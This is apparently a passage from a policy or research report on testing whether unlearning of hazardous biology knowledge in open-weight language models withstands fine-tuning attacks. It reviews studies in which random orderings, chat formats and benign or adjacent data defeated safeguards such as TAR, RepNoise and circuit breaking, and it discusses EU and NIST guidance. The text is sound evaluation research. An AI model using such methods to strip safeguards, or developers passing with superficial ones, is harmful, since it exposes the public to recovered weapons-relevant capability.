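The assessor also trains a reference model on the same text for the same number of steps. Few developers can afford such a model at full size, but they could train a smaller pair, as O'Brien's team did. They could also add invented facts to the pretraining data and unlearn them along with the hazardous ones. Public text doesn't contain the invented facts, so if one returns after fine-tuning on public text, the model must have kept it through unlearning. Developers would have to add these facts early, because Deeb and Roger found that facts taught just before unlearning can be easier to erase.

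The assessor needs to measure general ability before and after the attack. The earlier measurement is needed because a model broken by unlearning also scores badly on hazardous questions and can look secure. The assessor measures again afterwards because an attacker has little use for a model that no longer works.

Each attack needs several runs, and the assessor should report the one that recovered the most capability. Taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the top score is partly due to chance. To correct for this, the assessor can use half of the test questions to pick the strongest run, report that run's accuracy on the other half, and do the same for the reference model.

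### Why a failure settles more than a pass

If fine-tuning on unrelated data restores the capability, the removal deserves almost no credit as protection against anyone able to fine-tune, because everyone has such data. The assessor should then rate the model at the accuracy it regains after this fine-tuning. The removal would still hinder people who only type prompts, unless a business restored the capability by accident and offered the altered model to the public.

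One successful training run is enough to show that an attacker can recover the capability with the data used. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the datasets and length of training that the assessor tried. If the assessor used only unrelated data, a graduate with a textbook might still be able to recover the capability.

Unrelated data are cheap and involve no hazardous material, so it makes sense to test with them first and move on to expert data only if the model passes. But the assessor shouldn't assume that each level is stronger than the one before. Against NPO, ten papers from the retain set recovered more of the removed capability than five papers from the forget set did, so a model that passes the test with the supposedly strongest data still needs the other tests.

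### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A model scores 64% on a test like WMDP-Bio, and unlearning lowers this to 30%. The assessor fine-tunes the unlearned model on three kinds of data and does the same with a reference model that also starts at 30%.

| Fine-tuning data | Unlearned model | Reference model | Points the text teaches | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
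| Unrelated | 31% | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Adjacent text | 45% | 38% | 8 | 7 |
| Forget set | 60% | 58% | 28 | 2 |

The reference model's gain estimates what the text teaches. Subtracting it from the unlearned model's gain gives an estimate of recovery:

recovered = (unlearned model's gain) − (reference model's gain).

With adjacent text, this is (45 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 7 points. If the test has about 1,300 questions, chance could produce a gap of up to about four points between two equally good models. The seven-point difference is therefore probably real, but the one-point and two-point differences could be noise.

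Given the result for unrelated data, a business that trains the model on ordinary text, in the amounts tested, is unlikely to bring the removed knowledge back by accident. The same is true of an attacker whose best data is Wikipedia.

Adjacent text is more troubling because the attacker ends at 45%, and nearly half of the gain came from knowledge that the developer thought was gone. If the developer had decided beforehand that anything above 40% was too dangerous, better unlearning might still allow the release, since it could remove up to seven points and bring the attacker down to 38%. It couldn't remove the other eight points of the gain, because a model that never knew the subject learns those from the text.

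Training on the forget set raises the unlearned model's score to 60%, which is 94% of its original score. The reference model reaches 58% with the same data, so nearly all the gain comes from learning the forget set's contents rather than recovering removed knowledge. The 94% figure alone would wrongly suggest that unlearning had failed completely. The recovery rate, which compares an unlearned model with the original, therefore suits only data that can't reveal the answers. Even perfect removal would hardly have slowed this attacker, so the release decision depends on how many people could assemble the forget set and whether they would still need the model once they had.

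The subtraction assumes both models learn equally well from the same text, but unlearning can make a model learn more slowly. After training on the forget set, both models also score close to the original 64%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Scores from earlier in training might show one.

The conclusion would be very different if unrelated data had raised the unlearned model's score to 55% while the reference model's stayed at 30%. Text that everyone has would then have restored 25 of the 34 lost points, leaving little reason to run the other two tests.

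### Repeated runs and small changes

Some verdicts on safeguards have depended on details of the test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested two methods, RepNoise and TAR, whose developers had reported that they withstood long fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal signals on harmful requests into noise. TAR simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them, and its developers had reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

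Qi's team tested RepNoise with the original model, code and data, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original code had kept the order fixed, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. With five random orders, the most harmful run was nearly as harmful as the undefended model at two of the training settings.

The TAR paper reported that two attacks on its biology version failed and that a third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, near the original model's accuracy. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were real results from attacks that sometimes work.

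An attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds, so an assessment with too few runs can miss a real danger. If an attack works in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works three times in ten, assessors have a 70% chance of missing the danger with one run and a 17% chance with five.

Qi's team also found that attacks on both methods were more reliable with a widely used training library than with the inventors' own code. Training on general biology papers from the retain set restored most of the accuracy that TAR had removed, so the attacker didn't need the forget set.

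The question format also affected the result. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and graded its full written answers. TAR's developers separately discovered that biology text had got into their retain set and released a corrected model, which no longer showed this jump. On a test of hazardous knowledge alone, the corrected model would have looked like a clear improvement, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense and scored 4.8% on school arithmetic, against 74.4% for the original.

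Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the test assumed. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims in the same way. For an unlearned model, the developer would specify both the fine-tuning text and the amount of training.

### Eight unlearning methods under eleven attacks

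Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal signals. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy and a conversation score from 0 to 1 for five of the methods.

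| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The other three methods ended between 64% and 71%. No prompt attack on circuit breaking gained more than two points, so a developer who tried only prompts would have thought it almost perfect, but tampering recovered 40 points. TAR was the only method to resist tampering, but it had wrecked the model's ability to hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues give it little credit.

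Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points. So little training seems unlikely to have taught the models that much biology, though the study reports no reference model.

The adversarial fine-tuning used biology papers from the WMDP forget or retain sets, and the benign fine-tuning used WikiText. Across 65 versions of the unlearned models, the pattern of results with WikiText was closer to that of some prompt attacks than to that of fine-tuning on biology papers. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text is a weak attack, but it has the same flaw, because Che's team had also used WikiText as the retain set.

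The highest score in each row shows how much an attacker could recover, but not whether the attacker needed the forget set or only general biology papers. To judge how many people could carry out the attack, an assessor has to keep the results for each kind of data separate.

Testers can also use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt attack might recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the models with private prompt attacks that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

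### Harmless and malicious fine-tuning compared

The most systematic comparison of attackers concerns refusals. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, most of them without any special defence, and scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully they complied with harmful requests. The study doesn't test removed knowledge, but the same method applies to it.

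For each pair of model and attack, Hossain's team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They excluded results where the model's score on a general exam had fallen by more than a tenth. Without that limit, one model appeared very harmful even though its exam score had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but may give useless answers.

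Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Two of the nine attacks used harmless data, and these did much less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

This difference affects how a developer would judge CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking. CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average after malicious attacks at 0.85. A developer would consider it a modest improvement if they were worried about careless customers, but would see no benefit if they were worried about determined attackers.

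The share of harmful text also mattered. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a short attack in which only 2% of the data were harmful. On one model, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, no version of Booster or the other defence they tuned kept the score below 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would be reporting real protection, but against a much weaker attacker than most readers would imagine.

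These results come mainly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger size gave no protection in that trial.

### What official guidance asks for

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to meet their binding duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

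Signatories to the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. Their tests must also include elicitation, or efforts to bring out everything a model can do, that "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the developer's own risk scenarios. The code therefore covers realistic attackers and modified models, but it doesn't specify what training data to assume those attackers have.

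It is more precise about theft. Signatories protecting unreleased weights must plan for outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It gives no equivalent description of someone who downloads published weights and trains them.

A developer could still state the attacker's data in the report that the code requires before release. That report has to justify the release decision and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For an unlearned model, a leak of the forget set is an obvious condition to list.

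The main American text is the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). It recommends, but does not require, that developers fine-tune a model to find its best performance on dangerous tasks, and that they compare their testers' "expertise, resources, and time" with those of a likely attacker. If the attacker could do more, it recommends that developers allow for the gap when they interpret the results.

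An attacker's resources could include training data, but none of the draft's seven objectives calls for developers to describe those resources. The draft's list of possible safeguards mentions data in discussing fine-tuning services run by the developer, where customers might train a model "on data related to dangerous tasks". The developer of such a service can inspect what customers upload. The draft also excludes accidental harm, so it largely doesn't cover a business that restores a capability unintentionally.

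One recommendation is that testers find the "minimum level of access" at which they can misuse a model, from prompts alone up to the weights. An assessor could usefully adapt this by looking for the least informative data that restore a removed capability.

The draft also encourages developers to publish their data-filtering criteria where possible. Outsiders need this information to judge a filter, but it could also help an attacker choose adjacent text. A developer could publish the broad subject and amount of the data removed, and give the exact criteria only to outside testers.

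Casper and colleagues record that 2025 guidance from the UK AI Security Institute covers training data, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests and staged release. Their comparison gives only these headings and doesn't record whether the Institute asks developers to state an attacker's data.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes the clearest official reference to an attacker's data. It notes that people can fine-tune open-weight language models on datasets from a particular field, which could increase the risk from chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't propose a test for this risk.

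Without a common standard, developers choose their own tests. Casper and colleagues warn that this gives them an incentive to pass with superficial safeguards.

### Assuming the worst or assuming likely attackers

People who accept that developers should test modified models still disagree about how strong an attacker to assume. The disagreement is easier to follow if the expected harm from one kind of attacker is written as a product:

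P(tries) × P(gets the data) × P(succeeds with the data) × harm.

In a worst-case assessment, the assessor sets the second factor to 1 and looks for the highest possible value of the third. An assessor considering likely attackers instead tries to estimate both factors.

Che and colleagues defend the first approach by citing the engineering principle that builders should test a structure under more stress than they expect it to bear. Qi and colleagues add that, where misuse could cause critical harm, a safeguard that fails against some attackers has failed at its purpose. Estimates of the second factor are also poor. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, emphasizes how uncertain threat modeling is. The case for the first approach is stronger still because an open release is permanent and altered models are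 easy to share.

One reason to test against likely attackers rather than the worst case is that a model is only one part of an attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that an attacker may also need equipment and materials, and that controls on those can matter more than the model. A test that ignores this may block releases that would have done much good and little harm. A worst-case test can also be uninformative. Every model failed in Hossain's comparison, so the worst-case score alone does little to help a developer choose between them.

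A realistic assessment can assume a strong attacker. The policy institute IAPS (2024) asked NIST to recommend simulating adversaries who are well funded, persistent and highly motivated. But testers may lack the attacker's specialist knowledge, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that some realistic simulations would be too dangerous or unethical to carry out.

Much of this dispute is about how many attackers have each kind of data, and fine-tuning experiments can't measure that. The cost of good data, which O'Brien's team hoped would deter many attackers, is still a guess. But the experiments can measure the third factor separately for each kind of data. In the invented example, someone who assumes the worst would look at 60% and someone who expects only amateurs would look at 31%. Both can use the same report without accepting the assessor's view of who the attackers are, whereas a single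 worst-case figure would serve only the first reader. Where the harm could be catastrophic and the release is permanent, it seems better to assume the worst by default and require the developer to show that attackers can't get the necessary data.

### Risk added to what people already have

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond that posed by tools people can already use. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, urged NIST to reconsider release decisions with a focus on marginal risk. In its draft, which applies to marginal risk, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to account for the models and other digital tools an attacker already has. NTIA considered it unclear how much open models add to what people can find through closed models and search engines.

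The EU code uses a similar idea in two places. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can download a more capable model. They also have lighter duties for a model no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", which here means an earlier model with acceptable risks.

That second rule offers some protection against a baseline that rises with each release, the problem that Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss. An earlier model qualifies only if its developer has completed a full risk assessment or it was on the market before the code appeared. There must also be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Being available for download is not enough. If the earlier model loses this status, the newer model's developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment for the newer model.

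Marginal risk also depends on the attacker's data, because an attacker can fine-tune existing models too. A fair comparison uses the same text to fine-tune the new model and the best available alternative. In the invented example, suppose people can already download a model that scores 50% without fine-tuning. An attacker who uses adjacent text to bring the new model to 45% then gains nothing on this test. But if the best existing model reaches only 38% with the same text, as the reference model did, the release adds seven points, which are the points that unlearning failed to remove.

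With the forget set, the attacker reaches 60%, but the release adds only two points over such a model. Most of the danger comes from the attacker's text, so withholding the new model would do little against someone who already has that text. The low marginal risk is not evidence that the result is harmless.
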